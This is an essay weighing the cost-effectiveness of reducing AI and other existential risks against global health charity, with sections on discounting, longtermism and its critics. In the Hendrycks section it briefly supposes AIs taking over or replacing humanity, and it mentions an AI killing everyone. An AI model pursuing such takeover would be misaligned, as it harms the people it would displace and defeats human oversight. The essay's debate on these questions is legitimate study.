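A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. No single project will remove the whole risk, so a donor needs to know how much to pay for a small reduction. For example, lowering the probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

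Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. The best global health charities save a life for about $4,000, so saving 8,000 people through them costs $32 million. A project that achieves the one-in-a-million reduction for less than that is a better use of money. By the same reasoning, a reduction of a full percentage point is worth up to $320 billion.

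The cost of saving a life varies from one programme to another. GiveWell estimates that vitamin A supplements for children save a life for between $1,000 and $8,500, depending on the location. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million to charities that year and expected to save about 86,000 lives, counting only grants whose main purpose was to prevent deaths. That is less than $5,000 per life. Using $5,000 instead of $4,000 raises the limit from $32 million to $40 million, a small change compared with the disagreements about AI.

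The overall level of risk doesn't affect the value of a one-in-a-million reduction, but it does affect how hard the reduction is to achieve. If all of Coefficient Giving's planned $1 billion for 2026 went towards preventing extinction, it would have to save 250,000 lives in expectation to match the charities, by lowering the probability of extinction by about 1 in 32,000. The money would have to remove a larger share of the risk if the overall risk were lower.

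| Probability of extinction | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 part in 29,000 |
| 10% | 1 part in 3,200 |
| 5% | 1 part in 1,600 |
| 1% | 1 part in 320 |
| 0.1% | 1 part in 32 |
| 0.01% | Nearly a third |

People who put the risk at 5% and at 90% can agree that AI safety looks worth funding, because in both cases the money only has to reduce the risk very slightly. Someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should be sceptical.

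### What governments should pay

Governments routinely spend far more than $4,000 to save one of their citizens, so the case for public spending is easier to make. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and reason as follows:

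- **Risk:** Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together they give at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
- **Cost:** A ten-year programme would cost less than $400 billion. It would include vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety.
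- **Effect:** The programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- **Benefit:** The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at between $7 million and $16.5 million. At $7 million, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

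About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if nobody else counts. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions too cautious. They expect the programme to lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

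The programme's effect is the hardest number to defend. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and they judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, or 0.1 percentage points. That may be right, but it isn't based on measurement. On their cautious valuation, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, so there is little room for error unless one accepts the less cautious figures.

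The case for pandemic measures needs less guesswork because it holds even for pandemics no worse than COVID-19. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual probability of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed measures would cost.

There is no similar calculation for AI. The items in Shulman and Thornley's programme come to about $320 billion. At most $10 billion of that, or about 3%, would go to AI safety and governance, and almost all the rest would go to protection against pandemics. Their chapter is therefore a good argument for more public spending to prevent catastrophes, but a much weaker one for the rationalists' concentration on AI.

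Shulman and Thornley prefer cost-benefit analysis to the longtermist argument partly because it limits how much a government should spend. If it would be overwhelmingly bad for future generations never to exist, a government should be willing to cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would reject that. Under cost-benefit analysis, citizens would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them. They think a policy on this basis would lower existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one, because so much worthwhile work remains unfunded.

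### Lifland's objection

A programme can be excellent value for the US government and still do less good per dollar than bednets for a donor who can help people anywhere. If the programme lowers the risk of a catastrophe with five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves about five million people worldwide at $80,000 each. Even with a reduction of 0.5 points, saving each person costs $16,000, which is still more than with bednets.

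The forecaster Eli Lifland made this objection in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). He argued that people who want to do the most good should compare existential risk work with the best opportunities in the world, rather than with what the US government pays to save Americans. He then made rough estimates that counted only people alive today.

| Work | Cost per life saved, or the equivalent |
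|---|---|
| Reducing AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Reducing biological risk | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

AI safety has the lowest estimated cost per life saved, but Lifland concluded that it has no clear lead because the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. For the AI figure, he inferred from a guess by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that $100 million a year would remove 1% of the danger. Assuming 30 years of spending and a 10% risk, $3 billion would save eight million lives. If the money removed a twelfth as much of the danger, saving a life through AI safety would cost as much as through global health. The biological figure is even less reliable. The paper Lifland used implied a cost of about $104,000 per life, and he lowered it to $1,000 because the paper called its estimate conservative and because the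 same work would prevent smaller pandemics.

Commenters on Lifland's post raised two difficulties that strengthen his objection. The first is diminishing returns. One commenter calculated that lowering existential risk by a percentage point is better value than GiveWell's top charities if it costs less than $234 billion. The next point might cost $10 billion, but the one after it might cost $100 billion or more, which would remove most of the advantage over GiveWell's charities.

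The other difficulty with the argument from present people is that it gets weaker the later the catastrophe is expected, whereas the argument from the far future hardly changes. By 2100 most people now alive will have died of other causes, and the survivors will be old, so extinction then would take relatively few years of life from them. This matters little if AI is likely to kill everyone within ten years.

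Alexander had anticipated part of the objection in his original post. With seven billion people alive, he equated a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk with saving 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million through GiveWell's charities. He thought anyone with $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than that. Lifland found this far from obvious. The $30 million price is equivalent to $3 billion for a hundredth of a percentage point, which is only three times the most that one proposed fund hoped to pay, a gap well within the error of any such estimate.

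In the comments, Alexander replied that ordinary people do not choose this way. He said they would not start calculating if asked whether they would rather stop everyone they love from dying or give chickens bigger cages. He added that a perfectly consistent philosopher would have to settle other awkward questions, such as whether extinction is partly good because it would end the suffering of farmed animals. But he also wrote that his own longtermism rests on the idea that human extinction "would be extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Here he grants much of Lifland's point, because any loss beyond those deaths is not a loss of life for anyone now living.

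Fear for one's own life is also a weaker motive for individuals than Alexander's slogan suggests. The Department of Transportation's main figure implies that an American would pay about $12 to lower their own risk of death by one in a million. All 330 million Americans together would pay about $3.9 billion for the same reduction, over a hundred times the $32 million price at which it would be competitive with bednets. Self-interest therefore gives people a strong reason to vote for a government programme, but a poor reason to give up a career for AI safety. Lifland likewise thought that people who cared only about themselves and their families would do better to enjoy the time they have.

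### A priority with a price limit

The danger to people now alive can justify making existential risk a substantial priority, but not putting it above everything else regardless of cost. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone soon, removing that danger entirely would save 800 million lives in expectation, which is worth $3.2 trillion at GiveWell's cost per life saved. That would justify far more spending than today's, but it still sets a limit. Adding 10²⁴ future lives to the calculation would raise the limit beyond anything the world could ever spend.

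The difference is especially clear when safety requires delay. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. By Bostrom's reasoning, a one-point reduction in existential risk is worth more than ten million years of delay. Delay matters much more if we count only people now alive, because some of them would die waiting for new medicines. Suppose, for illustration, that safe advanced AI would save ten million of them a year. A one-point reduction in risk would save 80 million lives in expectation, so it would be worth eight years of delay. Someone who puts the total risk at 2% should then refuse to wait more than 16 years, even if waiting made AI perfectly safe, while someone who agrees with MIRI that the risk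 is much higher should still accept a halt of several decades.

MacAskill raised a similar worry in his reply to Alexander's post. People who learn to care about AI only for the sake of the present generation may decide that the benefits outweigh a small risk, and want to speed development up. He also warned that if AI progress slowed and the danger moved further off, these people would have no reason to look for the next-best way of protecting the future. MacAskill agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years, but he doubted that the two views would continue to overlap as more money arrived and the evidence changed.

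Some projects lose most of their appeal if only living people count. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges whose residents could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. These refuges would do little for almost everyone now alive, and Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay. MacAskill's main example is people solving the alignment problem but then using AI to entrench bad values permanently. People now alive would suffer under those values for one lifetime at most, so their interests account for only a small part of the loss.

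How much rationalists need the far future to justify their priorities therefore depends on what they believe about AI. Those who expect extinction within a decade or two, and think their work can noticeably lower the odds, could ignore future generations and keep the same priorities. The choice between AI safety and bednets is much closer for someone who puts the risk at a few per cent this century and is unsure whether more money would help.

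## The case for other priorities

Someone can care about the far future and still think survival gets too much attention, because a civilisation that lasts a billion years might waste most of its potential. Other critics reject the expected value calculation itself, denying that the number of people who might one day live should decide what anyone does now.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, treats the value of the long-term future as the product of two factors. "Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that would destroy nearly all the value of the future. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be on average if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a percentage of the best future it could feasibly reach.

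Expected value = Surviving × Flourishing

MacAskill and Philip Trammell give both terms technical definitions in a supplement, *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). A future counts as lost if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, even if some people remain alive in it. A "best feasible" future is at the 99.99th percentile, so the chance of a better one is one in 10,000.

MacAskill's example assumes an 80% chance of surviving and a future that, on average, achieves 10% of the best feasible value:

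- As things stand, the expected value is 0.8 × 10% = 8%.
- With no risk of catastrophe, it would be 1 × 10% = 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points.
- If every surviving future were as good as possible, it would be 0.8 × 100% = 80%, a gain of 72 points.

On these numbers, the loss from a mediocre future is 36 times the loss from not surviving. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

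Other estimates give very different results. If S is Surviving and F is Flourishing, the ratio between the two losses is S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F. In MacAskill's example, the ratio is 4 × 9 = 36. The first three rows below use Forethought's figures, and the last two apply the same formula to more pessimistic views about survival.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Loss from a mediocre future, relative to loss from not surviving |
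|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 5% | 10% | About half |
| 50% | 90% | About a ninth |

A reader of MacAskill's LessWrong summary, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), objected that nobody who studies AI closely should put the risk of disaster below 10%. MacAskill replied that he needs only a risk below 90%. That is correct if Flourishing (F) is 10%, because the mediocre future is the larger problem whenever the probability of survival (S) is greater than F. But MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments act, so by their estimate, survival is the larger problem.

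The same reader also expected a near-optimal future if people solve the alignment problem, because whoever ended up in charge would probably want others to flourish, given long enough to think about it. The last row of the table roughly represents this view. Many rationalists can therefore accept MacAskill's formula and keep their priorities, as long as they think alignment is hard and most of what follows it would be easy.

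### How a wonderful future could fall short

In an essay within the series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it would not be easy. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, with almost no animal suffering. This world might still achieve only a small part of what was possible:

- If value grows with the number of happy lives, a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a civilisation confined to the Solar System.
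- If digital minds are conscious, people might own vast numbers of them and leave them much worse off than they could be.
- If wellbeing requires friendship and understanding, a future full of blissful machines would miss almost everything of value. If only pleasant experience matters, a future of rich human lives would waste resources that could have produced more bliss.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define value through gambles. A future has 10% of the best feasible value if it is as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who gives the common-sense utopia that score should therefore hope for a gamble with an 80% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of the best future over the certainty of a peaceful world with a hundred billion happy people. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, and they distinguish hoping for a gamble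 from being entitled to impose it on others. Readers who would prefer the certain utopia should assign it a much higher value, which makes survival more important.

The huge populations used to defend the priority on survival are also a reason to care about whether humanity expands beyond Earth. The better someone thinks a galaxy of happy people would be than a happy Earth, the more they should worry that humanity will survive but never expand.

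### The worlds that need saving

Forethought's supplement gives another reason why preventing a catastrophe may achieve less than it seems: societies on the brink of destruction are probably badly run in other ways. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and Flourishing is 19%. In the badly run world, the risk is 38% and Flourishing is 1%. Average Flourishing is then 10%. But if our work turns out to have prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% probability that the world is badly run, and expected Flourishing falls to 1.9%, so saving the world is worth only about a fifth as much as it would be at the 10% average.

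This correction assumes that more dangerous worlds tend to be worse run. Forethought also gives a reason why danger might instead go with a more valuable future. If small amounts of computing power can support very capable AI, a takeover is more likely, but a future that goes well could also achieve more with its resources. MacAskill and Trammell find this less persuasive than the argument from badly run worlds, but they call the question debatable.

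Preventing human extinction may also matter less because someone else might use the future if humans did not. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if only humans died out. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. These are guesses, but if they are right, they reduce the value of preventing a pandemic more than the value of preventing an AI takeover, because a virus that killed only humans would leave the Earth and the stars available to successors, while an AI that spread through space could take them.

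### Whether anyone can improve the far future

A larger problem is not necessarily a better use of money. Forethought estimates that mediocre futures are about 100 times as large a problem as failure to survive and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. If neglectedness and tractability cancel out, as Forethought suggests in the supplement, work on improving mediocre futures should be about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. Yet Forethought concludes only that the two are "at least in the same ballpark". That caution seems right, because the tractability estimate is the least certain of the three and much of the case depends on it.

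There are good reasons to expect the work to be hard:

- Most people don't want to die, so evidence of danger can move them to act. Few care whether people in thousands of years make a subtle moral mistake. This makes the problem neglected, but it also makes it hard to solve.
- A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research. Rules about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems require many governments to agree.
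- Some of the decisions will come only after AI has transformed the world, when early work may be irrelevant and far more capable systems may be available to help.

MacAskill and Trammell reply that AI safety once looked just as unpromising. They were sceptical of it a decade before they wrote, when there was almost nowhere to work on it except Bostrom's institute and MIRI. Early research and new organisations then gave people useful work to do. This shows that a field can become tractable, but not how often that happens, because nobody keeps a list of speculative fields that failed.

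Most of MacAskill's proposals still concern AI. They include stopping small groups from using AI to seize power, deciding what values to give AI systems, settling what rights those systems should have, and slowing the pace at which AI improves itself. In *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode, MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why donors might spend money on AI labour during the period of fastest progress. Rationalists persuaded by *Better Futures* would therefore move some effort from keeping AI under control to deciding what people should use it for, but they would have little reason to leave AI for work on malaria.

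### A future full of suffering

MacAskill's formula assumes that Flourishing is positive. If the average surviving future contained more bad than good, raising the chance of survival would make things worse. Crisp (2021) argues in *Would extinction be so bad?* that the amount of suffering on Earth makes the value of its continued existence an open question. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves say that farming makes tens of billions of animals live in misery every year, and that this may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far.

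A larger civilisation could repeat such practices on a larger scale. One reader of MacAskill's summary thought that astronomical suffering was almost the default outcome, because settlers might take wild animals to other planets or create digital minds that suffer. Philosophers call risks of suffering on this scale s-risks.

People disagree about how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering should get roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. With a weight of 10, a future with more than one unit of suffering for every ten of happiness would be worse than nothing. He still suspects that improving good futures is the higher priority, because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create great evils, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. But he accepts that s-risks could come first on some values.

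A common reply to the pessimists is that only survivors can improve anything. If humans died out, wild animals would go on suffering from hunger, parasites and disease, with nobody left who might help them. Survivors could also abolish factory farming, or decide never to create minds that suffer. They could learn that they were wrong, which extinction would permanently prevent.

That reply is persuasive only if the survivors can still change course and want to. It fails if the first powerful civilisation makes cruel practices permanent, or if its members never come to care about the victims. The reply also doesn't show that survival should take priority over everything else. Someone who fears that the future will contain vast suffering has good reason to work on the treatment of animals and digital minds now, before cruel practices become permanent.

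### Duties to people who already exist

Other critics think an expected value calculation is the wrong place to start. In his 2022 essay *The New Moral Mathematics*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya compares saving a million lives today with lowering the probability of human extinction by one in a million. If extinction would prevent 8 trillion future lives, the reduction is worth 8 million lives in expectation, so a utilitarian should let the million people die. A utilitarian should also kill a million people if that would achieve the same reduction and have no other bad effects.

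Setiya mainly objects to the idea that creating more happy people is good in itself, which is a question in population ethics. Most people also think they may favour their own children over strangers and must not kill one person to save two, but Setiya does not claim that these convictions refute longtermism. Many effective altruists share them and apply expected-value calculations only to what they give away. Someone who has set aside 10% of their income to help strangers has already allowed for family and rights, and must still decide whether to count strangers who do not yet exist.

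MacAskill accepts that we have special obligations to people alive today, and says these generally favour work on survival over work on flourishing. Living people would, after all, be among the victims of an extinction. The obligations matter more when the choice is between work for the far future and bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, a donor would have to give a living person about 11 million times the weight of a future one to prefer bednets to asteroid detection, though a weight of about 11 is enough if there are only 10¹⁸ future lives. But the children who need the nets are strangers to most donors, and it isn't obvious that being alive at the same time creates a strong enough tie to justify even a weight of 11.

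### Crary on justice

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) makes the more radical objection that adding up wellbeing "from the point of view of the universe" hides the injustices that cause much of the world's misery. A calculation may record that a community is poor or sick, but only someone who knows its history can see that others dispossessed it, that the same institutions still harm it, and that it is owed reparations. If so, a donor who looks for the cheapest way to raise wellbeing will tend to relieve the misery without addressing the injustices that cause it.

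Climate change is Crary's main example. Ord and MacAskill rank it below AI and engineered pathogens because it is less likely to cause extinction. Crary objects that it is already killing people and driving them from their homes, and that the harm falls mostly on racialised and Indigenous groups whom past injustice has made vulnerable. She also finds the ranking weak even if extinction risk is the right standard. Ord thinks environmental damage could lead to extinction indirectly by causing political instability, and Crary does not see why an indirect route should make the problem less urgent.

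Defenders of effective altruism reply that they can evaluate social movements and use evidence from history and sociology. Crary thinks this reply fails because the evaluator would still be trying to judge from no particular standpoint. She may be right that such evaluators tend to overlook what they cannot count. But a donor with a fixed sum still has to choose between a climate campaign, a land-rights movement and AI safety, and Crary offers no way to compare them.

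Crary's argument also does little to answer concerns about the danger AI poses to people alive today. If an AI company exposes everyone to a substantial risk of death without their consent, it does them an injustice, and the victims include the communities Crary wants to protect. Crary doubts that preventing a robot takeover deserves priority over addressing climate change, but this is largely a disagreement about how likely a takeover is.

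She also reports a more moderate view from the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism. Singer doubts that we live at a uniquely important moment. If we do, he thinks educating people and helping them escape poverty are about as likely as anything else to change history for the better, and if we don't, they will still have been worth doing. This is a sensible hedge for a donor who has no idea what affects existential risk, but it gives little guidance to one who thinks a particular project would clearly reduce it.

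### Whether huge totals excuse present harm

The philosopher Émile Torres objects that astronomical numbers could be used to excuse almost anything. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay for Current Affairs, Torres imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001% of the 10²³ biological humans in Bostrom's estimate, which is 10 billion people. If each person benefits by a similar amount, anyone who simply adds up the benefits must leave the billion in poverty.

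Crary credits Torres with showing that if a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than millions of lives, it could justify policies that kill millions now. She accepts that many longtermists oppose such policies, but thinks their theory offers few safeguards against them.

Longtermists reply that some acts are wrong however much good they would do, a limit that is already part of Greaves and MacAskill's stakes-sensitivity argument. MacAskill also writes that he does not claim people should maximise the good regardless of the means. But the prohibition can't protect anyone if it is only a large harm to be weighed against the benefits. If killing a million innocent people counted as badly as losing a trillion lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10²⁴ lives would still outweigh it.

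Even a firm prohibition on killing does not resolve Torres's example, because leaving people in poverty is not killing them. A government could move its entire aid budget into asteroid detection without violating anyone's rights. Most longtermists would oppose that, since they also give weight to other moral views and to the needs of people now alive. But they add those limits to the expected value calculation, which cannot determine where the limits should be.

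### Who gets to decide

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both study existential risk, object to how few people set the field's priorities. They argued in 2021 that research on existential risk had come to depend on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism, longtermism and the hope that technology will transform human beings. They think it undemocratic for these beliefs, held by a small, wealthy and unrepresentative minority, to determine which dangers matter and what sacrifices would be acceptable, when the results affect everyone. They want methods that do not assume a particular vision of the future, and more public participation in decisions about risk.

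An existential catastrophe is by definition the loss of humanity's potential, so whoever defines that potential also decides what counts as a catastrophe. Most people have never been asked what they think that potential is. Someone who thinks humanity's purpose is to settle the galaxy could regard a permanent decision to stay on Earth as an existential catastrophe, while someone content with a small, happy, sustainable population could regard it as success.

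A longtermist can reply that the people who would suffer most from extinction can't vote in any election, because they don't exist yet. That is a reason to represent their interests, but it doesn't show that any particular philosopher or donor speaks for them. MacAskill says that people today have almost no idea what the best future would look like. He therefore hopes for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is low, many moral views can thrive and people make major decisions after careful reflection. This partly answers the objection, though much depends on the details.

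The democratic objection is weaker against a person who gives away their own money than against a government that imposes a policy. Crary argues that the difference is smaller than it looks, because tax exemptions for large charities reduce the money that voters can decide how to spend. The objection can also support the rationalists' cause. The public has not agreed to the risks that AI companies are taking, and MIRI proposes that governments stop the companies from taking them.

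### Replacing humans with AIs

In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay for AI Frontiers, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that utilitarian reasoning could endanger humanity's survival. If wellbeing matters equally whoever has it, as utilitarians hold, then the happiness of AIs would count too if they became sentient. They might be far more numerous than humans and feel much greater pleasure while using less energy. Giving them all the resources would then produce the most happiness, even if no humans remained.

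Hendrycks cites a paper in which Shulman and Bostrom discuss digital minds of this kind and consider a compromise that gives the digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium, but if the resources were the ten trillion stars of Bostrom's supercluster, humans would have a billion of them. His stronger point is that nobody could guarantee the arrangement. If the public voted to keep humans in control for good, people who thought this would forfeit a vastly happier universe might be tempted to release AIs that could take over.

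The population estimates used to argue for survival make this worry hard to dismiss. Greaves and MacAskill's largest scenario has about a billion times as many lives if digital minds are included, so someone who counts all lives equally would assign biological humans about a billionth of the value at stake. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, so replacing humanity with flourishing AIs might not count as an existential catastrophe. *Better Futures* is also open to work on making AI produce a somewhat better future even if it kills everyone. That may be a sensible precaution, but it is a different goal from keeping people alive.

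Effective altruists answered Hendrycks in a forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One commenter pointed out that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs may feel nothing or may suffer. Another noted that an AI with the wrong goals would probably not maximise anyone's wellbeing, so a utilitarian who wanted a universe of happy AIs would still need to solve alignment first. A third thought Hendrycks was rejecting impartiality merely because he disliked its conclusion, as slave owners might once have done.

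These are good reasons for a utilitarian to oppose reckless AI development today, but weaker reasons to protect humans forever, because they rest on uncertainty that later research might remove. It is unclear how many people in the industry would make the exchange. Hendrycks cites one estimate, by the researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior.

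Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that attention to people who want AI to replace us obscures a wider problem. According to Torres, many in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AIs but want "posthumans", such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers, to replace our biological species. Whether that would be extinction or a new stage of human life depends on whether an uploaded person is still the same person and whether people who refused to change could continue to live as they wished.

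*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes that, instead of counting everyone's wellbeing equally, an agent should multiply each being's wellbeing by its connectedness to that agent and add up the results. The formula gives utilitarianism if everyone's connectedness is 1, and egoism if it is 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else. Hendrycks places the right answer between the two, so a parent may care more about their child than about a stranger but still care about the stranger. Connectedness usually fades over time, which gives distant generations less weight without a separate discount rate.

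Adopting that theory would remove most of the force of the astronomical numbers, but the theory has a serious drawback. A commenter in the forum discussion reported that, by the theory's own figures, a family dog has about 75% as much moral weight as all strangers from other cultures combined. A theory that protects humanity's interests against those of happy AIs by giving foreigners so little weight doesn't capture common-sense morality either.

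### Reasons to preserve humanity without counting lives

Critics of the large estimates of the future's expected value can still care about extinction. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference survival makes is that other people will live on after them. One explanation of why this matters is that it adds good lives to the total, but there are other explanations.

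The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that every human being has become infertile and nobody has been born for 25 years. Nobody now alive would die any earlier, yet he expects that many activities would come to seem pointless. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* presents his argument that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own in one specific sense. We can know that we will die and still lead lives full of things we value, but the imminent end of humanity would threaten our ability to value them.

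The New Statesman (2020) gives medical researchers and political activists as examples of the people Scheffler has in mind. They know they may die before others reach their goals. The work of a researcher who expects a cure in 50 years would lose much of its point if humanity were going to end in 40.

This argument is about the interests and attachments of living people, so it requires no view about whether creating more people is good. But it may justify concern only for a future of modest length. Everyone knows that humanity will die out eventually, and few people are discouraged by it. If medical research and political reform keep their meaning as long as humanity lasts another thousand years, they provide little reason to care whether it lasts a billion.

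As *Why prevent human extinction?* explains, Scheffler also thinks that humanity itself is valuable, and that this gives us reason to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, under conditions in which people can flourish. This reason does not depend on our existing attachments or solely on how good the future lives would be. In a 2022 talk summarised by Long Now Boston, Setiya described a similar view, in which the continuation of the human story matters rather than the number of lives. On this view, the story is unfinished because the world is still unjust and ignorant.

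Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops that thought into a theory that completing certain work could make human history as a whole more meaningful, and that extinction would prevent this. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, replies that if the meaning of a history resembles the meaning of an individual life, it would give us reasons to prevent extinction that differ substantially from the ones Knutzen describes. The theory also oddly implies that, if unfinished work is the only thing that matters, extinction would stop being regrettable once the work was done.

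Reasons of this kind can justify concern about existential risk even for people who find Bostrom's numbers absurd, and they don't support replacing humanity with a larger population of machines. They are much less useful for setting a budget. A funder can use Scheffler's argument to explain why it would be terrible if no more children were born, but not to decide whether $32 million is better spent on bednets or on lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million.

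## Whether future lives should count for less

The argument from the size of the future requires that a benefit not lose value by coming later, a premise that Greaves and colleagues adopt explicitly. Economists, however, routinely discount the future, and over long periods even a low rate greatly reduces the value of benefits. At 1% a year, about 21,000 deaths 1,000 years from now would be as bad as one death today. Benefits that continued forever at today's level would be worth only about 100 times this year's benefits, or about 1,000 times at a rate of 0.1%.

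Three common reasons for discounting are that future people may be richer than we are, that they may never exist, and that they come later. People often confuse these reasons, but only the last, pure time preference, implies that future lives matter less.

### The Ramsey formula

In 1928 the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much a nation should save for the future. His work is the basis of a formula that many governments use to evaluate long-term projects:

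r = δ + ηg

- **r** is the social discount rate, the yearly return that a public project must earn to justify the consumption people give up for it.
- **δ** (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare loses weight because it comes later.
- **η** (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the good that another dollar does them.
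- **g** is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be about seven times as rich in a century. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to consumption (η = 1), an extra dollar will then do a seventh as much good as it does now. This is a reason not to make large sacrifices just to leave our descendants richer still, but the victim's wealth would not make a death a century from now any less bad.

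The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2018), in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, would therefore discount future consumption at roughly the market rate of interest, about 3–5% a year, but future welfare at less than 0.01%. Extinction would deprive future people of all the welfare in their lives, a much greater loss than a little consumption, so the ηg part of the formula does not apply to the value of those lives. The argument from the far future depends on δ.

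### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over discounting concerns climate change. In 2006 a review for the British government, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, called for deep and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Stern rejected pure time preference as unethical and set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity would die out. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%.

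William Nordhaus, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, thought this far too low. His paper *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) argued that Stern's conclusions would not hold under assumptions consistent with markets at the time. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) quotes his complaint that Stern had made "an extreme assumption about discounting". Nordhaus preferred a δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, which give a discount rate of 5.5%.

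The choice of discount rate makes an enormous difference over long periods. Ng (2010), in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, calculates that a million dollars 200 years from now is worth about $60,000 today at a rate of 1.4% and only $35 at 5%. A Cato Institute article reports that US estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon emissions went from $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term to $190 under Joe Biden. Different discount rates explain much of that change.

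Pure time preference (δ) accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's discount rate and Nordhaus's. The rest comes from assumptions about growth and about how much extra money is worth to richer people. Someone could therefore agree with Nordhaus about most of the gap and still give every future life full weight. But Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% is more than enough to defeat the argument from the far future.

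### The case against pure time preference

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, from an impartial point of view, the date of someone's happiness cannot affect its value. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". In *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, Mogensen cites two critics of utilitarianism who also reject pure time preference, John Rawls and Simon Caney. Caney argues that being born later doesn't make a person less deserving or their needs less pressing.

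In 1992 the economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit asked readers to imagine learning at the age of 21 that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had once wanted a second helping of dessert. If Cleopatra had discounted lives at 1% a year, she should have preferred saving one of her contemporaries to saving 700 million people today. Few people now alive would accept that their lives mattered so little then, and people in the year 4000 could object in the same way if we discounted theirs.

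Pure time preference also affects people who are already alive. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that this preference gives less weight to the lifetime welfare of younger people than to that of their older contemporaries. At 3% a year, a 20-year-old's life counts for a little less than half as much as a 45-year-old's, even if both can expect equally long and happy lives. A government that treated its citizens this way would have to justify the difference to the younger ones.

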